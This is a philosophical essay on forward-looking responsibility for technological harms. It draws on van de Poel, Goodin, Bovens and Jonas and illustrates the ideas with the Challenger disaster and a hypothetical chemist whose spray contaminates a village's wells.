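# Forward-looking responsibility for preventing harms from emerging technologies

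## What does it mean to be responsible before any harm has happened?

Forward-looking responsibility is the responsibility to notice possible harms and act to prevent them. Philosophers contrast it with backward-looking responsibility, which concerns what has already happened. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers even while everyone is safe, so she has to watch the water, keep the rescue board within reach and call back anyone who drifts towards the current. If a swimmer later drowns, people will ask whether she was responsible for his death. They will want to know what she did beforehand, what she could have seen from her chair, and whether it would be fair to blame her.

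Responsibility can mean being open to praise or blame for past acts, or having duties to attend to now. Many writers call these retrospective and prospective responsibility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, the word entered the modern European languages only towards the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about governments that would answer to their people. Twentieth-century philosophers tied it to free will instead, and they wrote far more about retrospective responsibility than prospective. Prospective responsibility matters for prevention because by the time anyone can assign blame, the harm has already happened.

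### Five senses of the word

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four things that people mean by responsibility: the duties of a role, the causing of an outcome, liability to punishment or payment, and the mental capacities of a normal adult. Later lists build on his. *Varieties of responsibility* (van de Poel and Sand, 2018) uses five senses: blameworthiness, accountability, liability, obligation and virtue. All five are normative, unlike the causal sense in "The faulty gasket was responsible for the breakdown", which places no obligation on the gasket.

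Accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking forms of responsibility. Someone who is accountable owes others an explanation of their conduct, and the threshold for accountability is low. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, imagine someone who suddenly slaps a companion during a conversation. The companion may demand an explanation immediately because she has good reason to suspect that the other person controlled the movement. If a seizure caused the slap, blame would be inappropriate, but her demand was still justified.

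Blameworthiness requires more. *Gone with the Wind*, an article on contamination from genetically modified crops, lists five conditions that usually have to hold, at least to some extent. The lifeguard must be able to act as a responsible agent (capacity), nobody may have forced her from her post (freedom of action), something she did or failed to do must be connected to the death (causality), she must have fallen short of some norm (wrongdoing), and she must have been able to anticipate that a swimmer could drown (foreseeability). On Ibo van de Poel's account, capacity, causality and a reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing are enough to make her answer for the death. The burden then passes to her, and she can escape blame by showing that she did not know or had no choice. Ignorance does not excuse her if it was culpable, meaning that she ought to have found out.

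Liability is the obligation to repair damage or compensate for it. Scholars disagree about whether it requires blame. Van de Poel and Sand report that Hart thought people are morally liable only for what they are to blame for, while the legal scholar Tony Honoré thought that causing the damage can sometimes be enough.

Responsibility can also be forward-looking, either as an obligation or as a virtue. A lifeguard on duty has an obligation to protect swimmers before anyone is in danger. If she also has the virtue of responsibility, it shows in how seriously she takes her obligations and in what she does when no instruction fits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that other people do not need to hold such a person responsible, because they can depend on her to hold herself responsible. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, bases his account of active responsibility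 on this virtue.

Distinguishing the senses of responsibility is useful in practice because they can interfere with one another. A company that blames its engineers for product failures gives them a reason not to look for defects. Van de Poel and Sand take this trade-off seriously, but they argue that the different kinds of responsibility have different functions, which need not conflict. This limited claim seems right, since investigators can require a full explanation of a failure without deciding in advance that someone will be punished for it.

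### Seeing to it

In 2011 van de Poel defined both forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. A is forward-looking responsible to B for X when A owes it to B to see to it that X. A is backward-looking responsible to B for X when it is fitting for B to hold A responsible for X. The second definition would be circular without an explanation of "hold responsible", which van de Poel takes to mean calling A to account or blaming A. Blame can be fitting even if B would do better to keep quiet. Including B in the first definition matters because A may owe different things to different people. A lifeguard owes something to the swimmers and something to the town that employs her, and these obligations may conflict on a crowded day with too few staff.

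Van de Poel and Sand explain that a forward-looking judgement of responsibility takes the viewpoint of a time when the harm has not yet occurred and somebody can still do something about it. A question about the past can therefore be forward-looking, such as what a dam's engineers owed the people in the valley in 1960, before anything had gone wrong. Asking today who would be to blame if the dam burst next year is backward-looking, because the question is judged from an imagined moment after the burst.

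The idea of "seeing to it" comes from the political theorist Robert Goodin. He distinguishes a duty to perform a particular act, such as raising the red flag when the wind passes a certain speed, from a responsibility for a state of affairs, such as swimmers' safety. The person responsible chooses the means. She may do the work herself, or rely on colleagues or a well-placed rope. At a minimum, Goodin argues, she must satisfy herself that some process is under way that will produce the result, check now and then that it still works, and change or replace it when it starts to fail.

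This kind of discretion disappears when only one act would keep the swimmers safe. The responsibility then amounts, for the moment, to a duty to perform that act. Goodin points out that it still differs from an ordinary duty. Looking for a way around a duty is evasion, but a person responsible for the swimmers is doing her job when she looks for another way to keep them safe.

Someone responsible for preventing a harm can fail in that responsibility even if, by luck, the harm never happens. In Goodin's example, a dog's keeper never checks whether it is hungry, but the dog eats well from the neighbours' rubbish. Goodin thinks the keeper has still been irresponsible, and he regards this as a more serious charge than failing to get the dog fed. Likewise, a lifeguard who sleeps through a calm afternoon has failed the swimmers even though they all go home, because she owed them her watchfulness.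 A clean safety record is therefore rather weak evidence that anyone has met a responsibility to prevent harm, particularly where the harm is rare.

Someone can fulfil a forward-looking responsibility even if harm follows. Van de Poel and Sand describe the director of a public transport company, who has to see to it that passengers travel safely. She hires qualified drivers, has them instructed, buys sound vehicles and keeps up the inspections. If a storm or a terrorist attack then injures passengers, she may still have fully discharged her responsibility. From cases like this, Van de Poel and Sand draw two conditions for ascribing a forward-looking responsibility to someone. The person must know at least one feasible process that leads to the result, and must be able to monitor that process and intervene in it to ensure the result under normal circumstances, though not under all circumstances.

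Goodin adds that responsibilities, unlike duties, can be partly fulfilled. A person either raised the flag or did not, but she can make a beach more or less safe. Some responsibilities also aim at an ideal that nobody will ever fully reach, and safety is plausibly one such ideal. It then makes much more sense to ask how far she has fulfilled the responsibility than whether she has.

Goodin's account does not limit X to the absence of harm. The legal scholar Peter Cane makes a distinction that Goodin's account lacks, between protective responsibilities, which are to avoid harm, and productive ones, which are to do good. The lifeguard's responsibility is protective, while a swimming teacher's is mostly productive, and she fulfills it when more children learn to swim. A firm that releases a new drug has both kinds, and fulfilling one does not fulfill the other. Curing some patients does not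 fulfill the firm's responsibility to those whose livers the drug damages.

### What blame after the event presupposes

In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), the legal philosopher Duff describes being responsible as being answerable for something, to somebody, within a shared practice. He argues that what people have to answer for afterwards depends partly on what they were responsible for attending to beforehand. Under English criminal law, as he describes it, parents are guilty of an offence if their child plays truant. This makes sense only because they were already responsible for ensuring that the child went to school. A neighbour who saw the child in the park during school hours had no such responsibility, and so has nothing to answer for.

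His example also shows how far the law can depart from Goodin's view. The offence is strict, so a parent cannot defend herself by proving that she told the boy to go to school and punished him when he did not. By Goodin's standard, she may well have done all she could to see to it that he went, but the offence depends only on his absence. Duff leaves open whether it is right to hold her so strictly responsible.

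Van de Poel describes two routes to accountability. A critic who accuses someone of breaching a specific duty has to connect the breach to the harm. If the person was responsible for seeing to it that the harm did not occur, the critic only has to show that they neglected this responsibility and that the harm occurred. A lifeguard who was asleep when a swimmer drowned therefore has to answer for the death even if nobody can prove that she would have reached him in time. People who accept a forward-looking responsibility have more to explain than people who only have rules to follow.

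The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that tests whether Duff's thesis holds where nobody had a prior duty to prevent anything. John slips in Jane's shop and breaks a vase. He was not careless, and the only sure way to spare the vase would have been to stay out of the shop, which nobody could ask of him. Yet most people think he owes Jane something for it, a responsibility that arises after the event without any earlier failure to prevent the damage.

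The encyclopaedia indicates how the thesis can be defended. All action imposes risks on others, so perhaps everyone has a standing responsibility to make amends when certain of those risks result in harm. On this view, John already had that responsibility when he walked in, and breaking the vase merely triggered it. But if every debt of repair counts as proof of an earlier responsibility to repair, no case can count against the thesis, and it no longer explains much about such debts. Duff is writing about criminal responsibility, and he remarks that civil cases may depend more on who should bear a cost than on who did wrong. His thesis is strong for blame and punishment but a good deal weaker for compensation, which a person may owe for a harm that it was never his job to prevent.

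### Technologies whose effects are still unsettled

A lifeguard has the advantage that people have long known how swimmers drown. An emerging technology is still under development, and its uses and effects are not yet settled or well known. Van de Poel and Sand mention climate engineering, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence as examples, and note that some risks of new technologies may be impossible to know before they occur.

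Nearly everything above is harder to apply to a new technology. The transport director could rely on inspections because others had learned what makes buses crash. The developer of a new organism may not know any process that reliably leads to safety, and "normal circumstances" means little for something that has never been in ordinary use. *Gone with the Wind* points out that if a farmer plants a modified crop that later proves harmful, his limited knowledge makes it hard to judge foreseeability, wrongdoing and causality afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in discussing euthanasia, that people who disagree about what someone should have been attending to will also disagree about blame. That applies at least as much to an industry in which nobody has yet agreed what a careful developer does. Still, one reason to act early is that designs and habits of use are often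 easier to change before they have spread.

Being responsible before any harm has happened includes learning about risks that are still uncertain. *Responsible Learning About Risks Arising from Emerging Biotechnologies* divides forward-looking responsibility for risk into four tasks: reducing risks, assessing them, managing them (which includes deciding which are acceptable) and communicating about them. The article extends these tasks from known risks to uncertain ones. It also points out that no one is specifically responsible for learning about uncertain risks, assessing them or telling others about them.

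When those responsible for preventing a harm do not act, someone else can voluntarily take on the responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of a woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. It would be unreasonable for others to make her responsible for the safety of the streets, because she cannot lower the speed limit or install a traffic light. That responsibility belongs to the civil servants or the city council. When they do nothing, she takes it on herself, putting up warning signs, organising the neighbours and perhaps running for the council. Van de Poel and Sand consider this reasonable as long as she has grounds to believe that she can gain the knowledge and control she lacks. It is also usually more than morality requires of her. Once she has taken on the responsibility, however, she acquires obligations to see to it that the streets become safe and to work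 for the powers she needs to do so.

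## What does Bovens require of a responsible person?

Unlike the woman who takes on the safety of her neighbourhood's streets, most people who could prevent a harm from a new technology work inside a large organisation. They have a boss to obey and colleagues they could let down, and they see only part of what the organisation does. Bovens, in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), starts from the misconduct of such organisations. Outsiders can rarely tell who should answer for what a company or a ministry does, because so many people contribute to it in different ways. Scholars call this the problem of many hands.

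Bovens compares four ways of deciding who answers after the event. Outsiders can hold the organisation itself to account as if it were a person, or make the person at the top answer for everyone. They can also make every member answer for the whole, or each member only for his or her own part. He finds this last model, individual accountability, the most promising, provided individuals have had the chance to behave responsibly. It is hard to blame a technician for staying silent about a crack if the firm dismisses anyone who mentions cracks. A theory of blame therefore needs an account of how people inside an organisation should act beforehand.

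### Why active responsibility is a virtue

Bovens calls backward-looking responsibility passive and forward-looking responsibility active. Passive responsibility begins when someone else demands an explanation, whereas an actively responsible person acts on her own initiative, often before anyone has asked her to. The textbook *Ethics, Technology, and Engineering* (Van de Poel and Royakkers, 2011) adopts this distinction and treats active responsibility as both a duty and a virtue. Bovens treats it mainly as a virtue.

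One reason to treat responsibility as a virtue is that a duty covers only what somebody thought to include in it. In a large organisation, dangers often fall between two employees' job descriptions, so neither has a duty to look for them. Someone with the virtue looks for them anyway. A virtue also shows in conduct over time, so good intentions or a single brave act are not enough to establish that a person has it.

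The two kinds of responsibility can support each other. Pesch (2020), in *Responsibility in a complex world*, notes that courts, elections, market competition and peer review all let others hold individuals to account. People who know they may be punished consider this before they act, and Pesch expects them to behave more virtuously as a result. This is plausible for harms that a court could later trace to one person. The prospect of punishment helps less with a new technology, whose effects may appear late and in unexpected forms, and Pesch thinks such effects make active responsibility more necessary.

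Bovens also writes about accountability as a virtue distinct from active responsibility. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a set of standards for judging how public officials behave, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which others can call an official to account. An official who openly explains all her decisions, including why she never looked for a danger, has the virtue of accountability but could still lack active responsibility.

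Van de Poel and Royakkers take from the 1998 book five features of active responsibility. An actively responsible person:

- perceives adequately that a violation of norms threatens;
- considers the consequences;
- is autonomous, meaning that she can make her own independent moral decisions;
- acts on a code that is verifiable and consistent;
- takes the obligations of her roles seriously.

### Noticing that a norm is at stake

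A norm here is any standard that people ought to meet, from a legal limit on emissions to the ordinary expectation that a bridge will hold. Perceiving a threatened violation means noticing that things are heading towards a breach while there is still time to prevent it. Inspectors who find a breach afterwards may do useful work, but they are too late to prevent that breach.

Someone who does not notice the threat has no occasion to exercise the other four features. An engineer may be independent-minded, consistent and loyal to her profession and still approve a dangerous design because the danger never occurred to her.

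The developers of Google Earth seem to have been in this position. Van de Poel and Royakkers note that users can study a neighbour's garden in great detail, and that terrorists could use the images to plan an attack. One of the developers later admitted in a documentary that these were important questions. The team had not considered them because it was so absorbed in the technical challenge. Nothing in the story suggests that the developers would have ignored privacy if they had thought of it. Van de Poel and Royakkers call the developers' motive technological enthusiasm. They do not condemn it, since it is good for engineers to enjoy their work, but they worry that enthusiasts easily overlook harmful effects and social constraints.

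People can also miss a norm by treating a question as purely technical. Efficiency is the ratio between the goal achieved and the effort required. Somebody has to choose the goal and decide what counts as effort, but many engineers like the concept because it seems to involve no moral or political choice. A technology can save money but waste energy. An engineer who reports only that a power station is efficient may have chosen between lowering the owner's costs and saving scarce fuel without noticing the choice.

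Johan van Veen, a Dutch civil engineer, shows what adequate perception can involve. By 1934 there were signs that some Dutch dykes were too low, and in 1939 a colleague in the public works agency supported this suspicion with models. Van Veen had worked on the coast and studied the history of hydraulic engineering, and he gradually became convinced that his contemporaries had vastly underestimated the danger of storm floods. In 1953 a flood killed 1,835 people and forced more than 72,000 from their homes. Anyone could have held the norm that dykes should keep the sea out, but recognising before the flood that this norm was under threat took specialist knowledge and years of attention. Perceiving the threat was not enough to get the dykes raised, because van Veen's superiors did not welcome his conclusions.

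The word "adequate" also rules out seeing threats everywhere. If a safety officer reports every rattle as an emergency, her colleagues soon learn to ignore her. Adequate perception therefore includes a sense of proportion. It is difficult to judge in advance how much alarm a faint signal deserves, though the judgment always looks easier in hindsight.

People can probably improve at this. Van de Poel and Royakkers want engineering students to acquire moral sensibility, the ability to recognise social and ethical issues in engineering, before they learn to analyse or argue about them. This is partly because, over some ten years of teaching, they found that students tended to jump to conclusions about moral cases and overlook relevant facts. In *Regulation or Responsibility?*, Coeckelbergh (2006) recommends training engineers' moral imagination, which can help them see the moral relevance of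 a design problem, think of other designs and picture how a design might turn out. He supports this with argument rather than measurements, and proposes empirical research to take the idea further.

What an engineer notices also depends on her surroundings. Pesch argues in *Engineers and active responsibility* that engineers have no societal institution of their own to help them recognise and reflect on the values in their designs. They have to rely on the market, science and the state instead, which makes engineering a hybrid activity. A scientist who overstates a result can expect a reviewer to object, but an engineer's design may satisfy the customer, the reviewer and the regulator while neglecting a value that none of them protects. If Pesch is right, some failures of perception that look like personal carelessness have an institutional cause.

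### What the other four features add

Considering consequences means asking how an action, or a failure to act, will affect other people. It overlaps with perception, although the two are listed separately. A Google Earth developer who had asked who would use the program, and for what, would probably have noticed the privacy issue. So perception comes first, but a habit of thinking about consequences is one way people come to perceive problems.

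A person can fail to consider consequences adequately by considering only those she cares about. Wernher von Braun, who designed rockets for the German army and later for the American space programme, planned carefully, but his planning was about his rockets. He later explained that he had joined the Nazi party because refusing would have meant giving up his life's work. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp helped to build his V2 rocket, and according to van de Poel and Royakkers an estimated 10,000 people died during its development and production, more than died in the bombings. They think von Braun probably knew about the prisoners' conditions.

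For Bovens, autonomy is a capacity for independent moral judgement. It differs from the freedom of action that matters for blame. Van de Poel and Royakkers hold that an employee whose boss threatens to block her promotion still has freedom of action, though they think the pressure somewhat reduces her responsibility. Her autonomy depends on how she uses that freedom, and she fails if she lets her manager's opinion or the mood of the meeting replace her own judgement. She can still listen to others, and an engineer who changes her mind because a colleague has found an error in her calculation is as autonomous as before.

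The requirement of a verifiable and consistent code guards against independent judgement that is mere whim or fanaticism. A person has such a code, written or not, if she acts on standards that others can check her conduct against and applies them in the same way to like cases. Someone who demands strong evidence of danger from people she dislikes and weak evidence from her friends fails this requirement, even if she is sincere. A consistent code can still be bad, as a gangster's may be, so the requirement only works alongside moral limits on what the code can contain.

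The last set of demands comes from a person's roles. Van de Poel and Royakkers observe that a person usually has several roles at once, such as employee, expert, colleague and parent, and that each carries its own responsibilities. Taking these seriously includes routine tasks, such as reading a test report before signing it. People fail when they neglect such obligations, and also when they use one as an excuse, as when an expert says that she only supplies figures and that others decide. Van de Poel and Royakkers hold that moral responsibility can extend beyond a person's roles and can also restrict them. Their example is the role of Mafioso, which comes with immoral responsibilities that nobody ought to fulfil.

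### Whose expectations come first?

An employee with all five features still needs to know whom to be loyal to when people expect different things of her. Bovens distinguishes five conceptions of responsible conduct in organisations. On the hierarchical conception, a responsible employee faithfully does what her superiors ask. On the personal conception she follows her conscience, on the social conception she stands by her colleagues, and on the professional conception she upholds the standards of her profession. On the civic conception she remains a citizen at work and has to respect her duties to the public.

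Bovens favours the civic conception. It fits the problem he starts from, because loyalty to superiors does not protect against misconduct that comes from the superiors themselves. Loyalty to colleagues can turn into covering up for them. An employee may resist out of conscience, but people's consciences can disagree, and outsiders have no good way to check them. Professional standards are easier to check, but they can also serve the profession's own interests. For example, van de Poel and Royakkers describe how American engineers who promoted efficiency in the early twentieth century were partly trying to raise their own standing against managers.

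The civic conception has drawbacks too, because citizens disagree about what the public interest requires, and an organisation could hardly function if every employee reopened every decision in the public's name. Bovens treats when an employee may legitimately disobey her superiors as a separate problem. His preference for the civic conception settles where her loyalty finally lies, but it does not make ordinary obedience suspect. On most working days, following any of the five conceptions would probably lead her to do the same thing.

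### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission traced the failure to an O-ring, a rubber ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets and could not work properly in the cold. Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, had made the boosters. Van de Poel and Royakkers use the disaster to explain the conditions for blame, but their account also lets us try out Bovens's five features.

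Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had voiced doubts about the O-rings a year earlier. In July 1985 he warned the company's management in a confidential memo that lives were at risk. Thiokol set up a project group to investigate the problem but gave it too little material and money to do so properly. One of the group's managers sent a senior executive a further appeal for help, but nothing concrete followed.

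On the evening before the launch, with frost in the forecast, NASA and Thiokol held a telephone conference. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below about 11 degrees Celsius. The NASA representatives replied that the data did not show the launch to be unsafe. Thiokol's side then left the line to confer, and its general manager said they had to make a management decision. Four managers voted without the engineers and told NASA it could launch. NASA accepted this without further questions, and its higher management never heard about the dispute.

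Both sides knew that cold could damage the seals. Van de Poel and Royakkers conclude that Boisjoly, Thiokol's managers and NASA's project team could all have foreseen a disaster, even without conclusive proof that one would occur, so the managers could not plead ignorance. But a person can know about a risk without perceiving that a norm is under threat. NASA's policy was that a flight had to be proven safe. During the conference, its representatives instead asked the engineers to prove that this one was unsafe, and nobody with the power to stop the launch seems to have treated this reversal as a breach. Boisjoly saw a threat to the astronauts, while the managers, judging by their conduct, saw a technical disagreement in which the evidence was incomplete.

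The two sides also considered different consequences. Boisjoly warned about the loss of life. NASA had postponed the launch several times, other missions were waiting, and the public was eager because a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, was on board. Several Thiokol employees later said that NASA was about to decide whether to extend the company's contract. A manager who ignored these consequences would have done the job badly, but the managers failed by letting them outweigh seven lives while the engineers' central doubt remained unanswered.

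The managers showed some autonomy in overruling their own experts, but they were much less independent of their customer, NASA. Boisjoly held to his judgement when both his employer and NASA wanted a different answer, though he had no power over the result.

The requirement of a verifiable and consistent code most clearly separates Thiokol's engineers from its managers and NASA. The engineers gave a temperature below which they would not launch, and anyone could compare it with the forecast. NASA also had a checkable standard, but its representatives reversed it when it became inconvenient. Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation within one evening, although van de Poel and Royakkers mention no new evidence to justify the change.

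Role obligations are harder to judge. As an employee, Boisjoly owed his company loyalty and had to listen to his superiors, but as an engineer he also owed it sound technical advice that took the risk to the astronauts into account. He fulfilled both roles for as long as he could by pressing his objections inside the company. The managers also took seriously their role of looking after the firm's business, but they were at fault for treating it as their only one. Because they decided whether the rocket was fit to fly, they also had obligations to the astronauts.

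Van de Poel and Royakkers suggest that Boisjoly himself might have intervened more effectively before the telephone conference, or gone to the press. They add that going public could have lost him his job and harmed his family, and that this arguably reduces his responsibility. The five features alone do not settle when employees should take a warning outside the organisation, which is a question about whistleblowing.

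If the seals had happened to hold that morning, the managers would still have failed in the same respects, and the engineers' advice would have been just as sound. Luck would not have cleared the managers, just as it did not clear Goodin's dog keeper. Knowing how the case ended can make this harder to see, because the outcome makes Boisjoly look wise and the managers reckless.

### Is the list complete?

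Garrath Williams, the philosopher who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on responsibility, understands responsibility as a virtue to be a readiness to respond to many normative demands at once. Institutions define many of people's particular responsibilities. They also rely on responsible people to keep them going and repair their failings, and no job description is sufficient for that.

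Bovens's list fits this picture in most respects. It includes norms, consequences, personal judgement and roles without reducing them to one principle. Williams's idea of responding highlights persistence, which is not prominent in the list. An engineer could notice a threat, think it through independently, apply a consistent standard, write the memo that her role requires and then forget about it. She would meet much of what Bovens asks, but few people would call her responsible. Goodin's demand for continued checking is a useful supplement. A generous reading of Bovens can include persistence under taking role obligations seriously, but stating it separately seems better.

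### When no norm exists yet

Bovens asks people to perceive threatened violations of norms, but a new technology may threaten an interest that no existing norm protects. For example, before satellite images were available to everyone, few people had reason to form a rule about how closely a stranger might inspect their garden from above. An engineer who looked only for violations of accepted rules would have found none, and could have considered herself responsible while missing the threat to privacy.

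The best reply is that norms exist at different levels of generality. There may have been no rule about satellite images of gardens, but people already had a norm of respecting one another's privacy. Perceiving adequately includes seeing that an old, general norm applies to a case its authors never imagined, and Coeckelbergh's moral imagination is meant to help with that. Engineering codes already contain such general norms. For example, the code of the American National Society of Professional Engineers, which van de Poel and Royakkers cite, puts the safety, health and welfare of the public first.

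This reply works less well when nobody yet knows what a technology will do, because even a general norm against harm doesn't alert people to harm they cannot see. *Gone with the Wind* discusses genetically modified crops and connects responsibility under uncertainty with epistemic virtues, the qualities that make someone good at finding things out. It suggests that owners of such crops can study how far the plants spread and demand designs that make them easier to trace. The philosopher James Montmarquet, whom the article follows, names impartiality and intellectual courage among these virtues. He also includes community, because people who trust only their own inquiries can become dogmatic.

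With that addition, Bovens's account can cover much of what is new about new technologies. It still has difficulty where people dispute whether an interest deserves protection at all, because better perception cannot settle that dispute. The most a responsible developer can do is raise the question while the design can still change, and avoid settling it alone and in her own favour.

### When autonomy and role pull apart

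Boisjoly had different duties in his two roles, and only one set agreed with his independent judgement. A critic may say that if the five features can conflict, they offer no guidance when people need it most. An employee can defend obeying by saying that she took her role seriously, or defend refusing by citing her autonomy.

The features Bovens requires limit one another. Professional responsibility, as van de Poel and Royakkers define it, extends only as far as morality allows, so an employee cannot justify helping to cause a serious wrong by pointing to her job. Autonomy is also limited, because a person who refuses must show that she is acting on a standard that others can check and that she would apply in similar cases. Mere stubbornness does not qualify. Under the civic conception, protecting the public takes priority over obedience when the two conflict. By these tests, Boisjoly acted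 responsibly when he refused to endorse the launch, but a manager who appealed only to loyalty would not meet them.

On Williams's account, responsibility is a readiness to respond to many demands, so dealing with conflicts between them is part of the virtue, much as facing danger is part of courage. This is a convincing description of the virtue, but it also means that Bovens's features do not form a procedure with a single correct result. In a less extreme case than Challenger, two responsible engineers could weigh the same demands and decide differently.

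A more troubling objection to any account that relies on virtue is that a virtuous person may still fail to prevent harm. Boisjoly does well in the comparison, but seven people still died. After the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the engineering ethicist Joseph Herkert and colleagues called for more moral courage among engineers. *Repentance as Rebuke*, an article about a safety engineer at the American aviation regulator, argues instead that if engineers need moral courage simply to do their jobs, the system has failed, and heroism on the front line cannot be relied on to repair it.

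Bovens can accept most of this, since he makes individual accountability depend on people having the chance to behave responsibly. Coeckelbergh takes a similar position on regulation and wants rules that support both engineers' autonomy and their responsibility. Van de Poel and Royakkers report such changes after the Challenger disaster, when engineers gained more say and the power to halt a flight if they had doubts. An engineer who can stop a launch as part of her job no longer has to choose between her judgement and her role, but she still has to notice that something is wrong.

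## Why would the makers of a technology owe anyone prevention?

Bovens's description of how a responsible person behaves does not establish that manufacturers owe anyone that kind of vigilance. There are at least four arguments that they do, based on the risks they impose, the power they have, the vulnerability of other people and their role as makers.

A hypothetical case makes the arguments easier to compare. A chemist sells a spray that keeps jackets dry. Rain washes the spray off the jackets, and it seeps into a village's wells. Some of the villagers will get kidney disease from drinking the water for years. The chemist doesn't know this. A hydrologist with no connection to the chemist's company finds the spray in the wells and works out where it comes from. An investor owns shares in the company, collects his dividends and has never asked what is in the spray.

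### Imposing a risk

The most familiar argument starts from what the chemist does to the villagers:

1. Everyone has an equal claim to act freely and to be secure in body and property.
2. People who expose others to a risk without guarding against it enjoy their own freedom at the expense of the others' security.
3. The makers of a technology expose others to risks.
4. Therefore, makers must guard against those risks.

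The idea behind the first two premises comes from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the law should protect both people's freedom of action and their security by giving everyone responsibilities in advance and holding people responsible when they breach them. Ripstein leaves open whether this also applies to morality, but fairness seems to matter in morality as well as in law.

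A maker such as the chemist cannot simply offer to pay for any damage instead of preventing it, because the villagers have signed no contract accepting those terms and money will not restore their kidneys. People do sometimes agree to such terms. In one of the encyclopaedia's examples, someone who hires a car may have to pay part of the repair costs after an accident that was not her fault, because the contract said so.

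Under the risk argument, makers owe care in proportion to how likely and how bad the harm is, though people will disagree about how much care that is. The argument cannot oblige them to remove every risk, since anyone who drives a car or lights a fire imposes some.

### Power over the future

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that modern technology had made older ethics inadequate. He developed this view most fully in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), but much of it was already in his essay *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), which begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. The people it describes plough the earth every year without wearing it out, and they cannot empty the sea with their nets. Under the older ethics, Jonas argues, people had moral duties only to one another, and mainly to those alive and nearby, because nature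 could take care of itself. Nobody had to answer for the distant, unintended effects of a well-meant and well-considered act.

Technology changed this, in his view, because its effects now spread across the planet and far into the future. They also add up, and many are irreversible. His argument can be put like this:

1. People's responsibility reaches as far as their power.
2. Modern technology gives people, acting together, the power to ruin the conditions of human life far into the future.
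3. There ought to be human beings in the future, living lives worthy of the name.
4. Therefore, those who use this power must preserve the conditions for such lives.

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Immanuel Kant asked whether a person could, without contradiction, will that everyone act on her principle. Jonas points out that a person can want the present generation to live well and humanity to end afterwards without contradicting herself. He therefore adds his own imperative, that the effects of people's actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He concedes that its ultimate basis can only be metaphysical, so a sceptic could reject it without being inconsistent.

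Most cases do not require such an ambitious premise. If people will be living in the village in fifty years, they will need clean water, and that is reason enough not to poison the wells. Jonas needs the stronger premise for technologies that might end humanity or change what it is to be human. One of his examples is a treatment that would greatly extend people's lives. There would be room for fewer children, and the world would lose some of the freshness that comes from people seeing it for the first time. Jonas claims that older ethics offers no guidance about such a change, and he does not claim to know whether it would be worse overall.

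He addresses his imperative to public policy rather than private conduct, because only collective action has effects on this scale. The imperative is therefore a weak basis for deciding what an individual chemist owes a particular village. It applies much better to governments, and arguably to any company powerful enough to affect the conditions of life for everyone.

### Depending on someone else's choices

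In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin starts from duties that hardly anyone disputes, such as those to family and friends. Goodin thinks these duties arise because the other person is especially vulnerable to what we do, whereas a common explanation is that people take them on voluntarily, much as they make promises. Society decides who will look after a child, usually the biological parents. But according to a passage quoted in *Parental Responsibility*, an online commentary on the book, Goodin holds that the responsibility itself comes from the child's vulnerability.

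If that explains what parents owe their children, it should also apply to strangers who are in a similar position. Applied to technology, the argument runs:

1. People have a special responsibility to protect others to the extent that those others are vulnerable to their choices.
2. Users and bystanders are vulnerable to the choices of a technology's makers.
3. Therefore, makers have a special responsibility to protect them, and they owe most to those who are most exposed.

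The first premise is close to the wording in *The Vulnerability Principle*, another commentary on the book. For Goodin, to be vulnerable is essentially to be under threat of harm, so protecting the vulnerable mostly means preventing harm. The chemist therefore owes more to the villagers than to her customers, because a customer can read the label and stop using the spray, while the villagers do not know it exists and may have no other water.

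A critic could reply that people must keep their promises even to someone rich and self-sufficient, who hardly seems vulnerable. Goodin applies his principle to promises too, with some plausibility, because anyone who relies on a promise can suffer when the other person breaks it. But this stretches the word "vulnerable" quite far, so it seems safer to treat vulnerability as one important source of duties than as the only one.

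Goodin suggests in passing that future generations are among the vulnerable. People not yet born cannot bargain with a technology's makers or protest outside their factories. His argument therefore supports some of Jonas's conclusions about future people without relying on the claim that humanity must continue.

### Relying on a role

A ship's captain is responsible for the safety of the ship. Passengers do not inspect the hull themselves, because they assume that the captain has seen to it. A similar argument can be made about people who make things:

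1. Whoever takes on a role acquires the duties that go with it.
2. Other people rely on those duties and take fewer precautions of their own.
3. Users and the public rely on the makers of a technology to see to its safety.
4. Therefore, makers must see to its safety.

The role argument is helpful because we can use it to identify who should do a particular job. It works less well for a new technology, since people may not yet agree on what the maker's role includes. The chemist could say that her job is to make a spray that keeps people dry, and that water quality is someone else's concern.

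Goodin's view offers a way to answer her. According to *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, he thinks the vulnerabilities of the people in a relationship shape many of the duties that come with their roles. Other people's vulnerability is then the reason someone should act, and a role can settle who that is. If this is right, the chemist cannot reduce her duties simply by describing her job more narrowly.

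### The chemist, the hydrologist and the investor

All four arguments can give the chemist a duty even though she knows nothing about the wells. Her ignorance may excuse her from blame, but a duty to prevent harm would be of little use if people could avoid it by not looking for risks. She imposes the risk whether or not she knows about it, so guarding against it includes finding out where the spray goes. The villagers also depend on her choices either way. The role argument is less certain, because it depends on whether people expect makers of sprays to test where they go.

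Jonas is the strictest about ignorance, which he says is no longer an excuse. He makes gaining knowledge a prime duty, but admits that people's ability to predict consequences will lag behind their ability to make things. He says they must therefore also recognise how much they do not know and restrain themselves accordingly. For a product like the spray, this could mean selling it in one region first. If no available test would have revealed the danger, the chemist may have done all she could. Her duty changes as soon as she hears from the hydrologist, because she can then stop selling the spray and warn the village.

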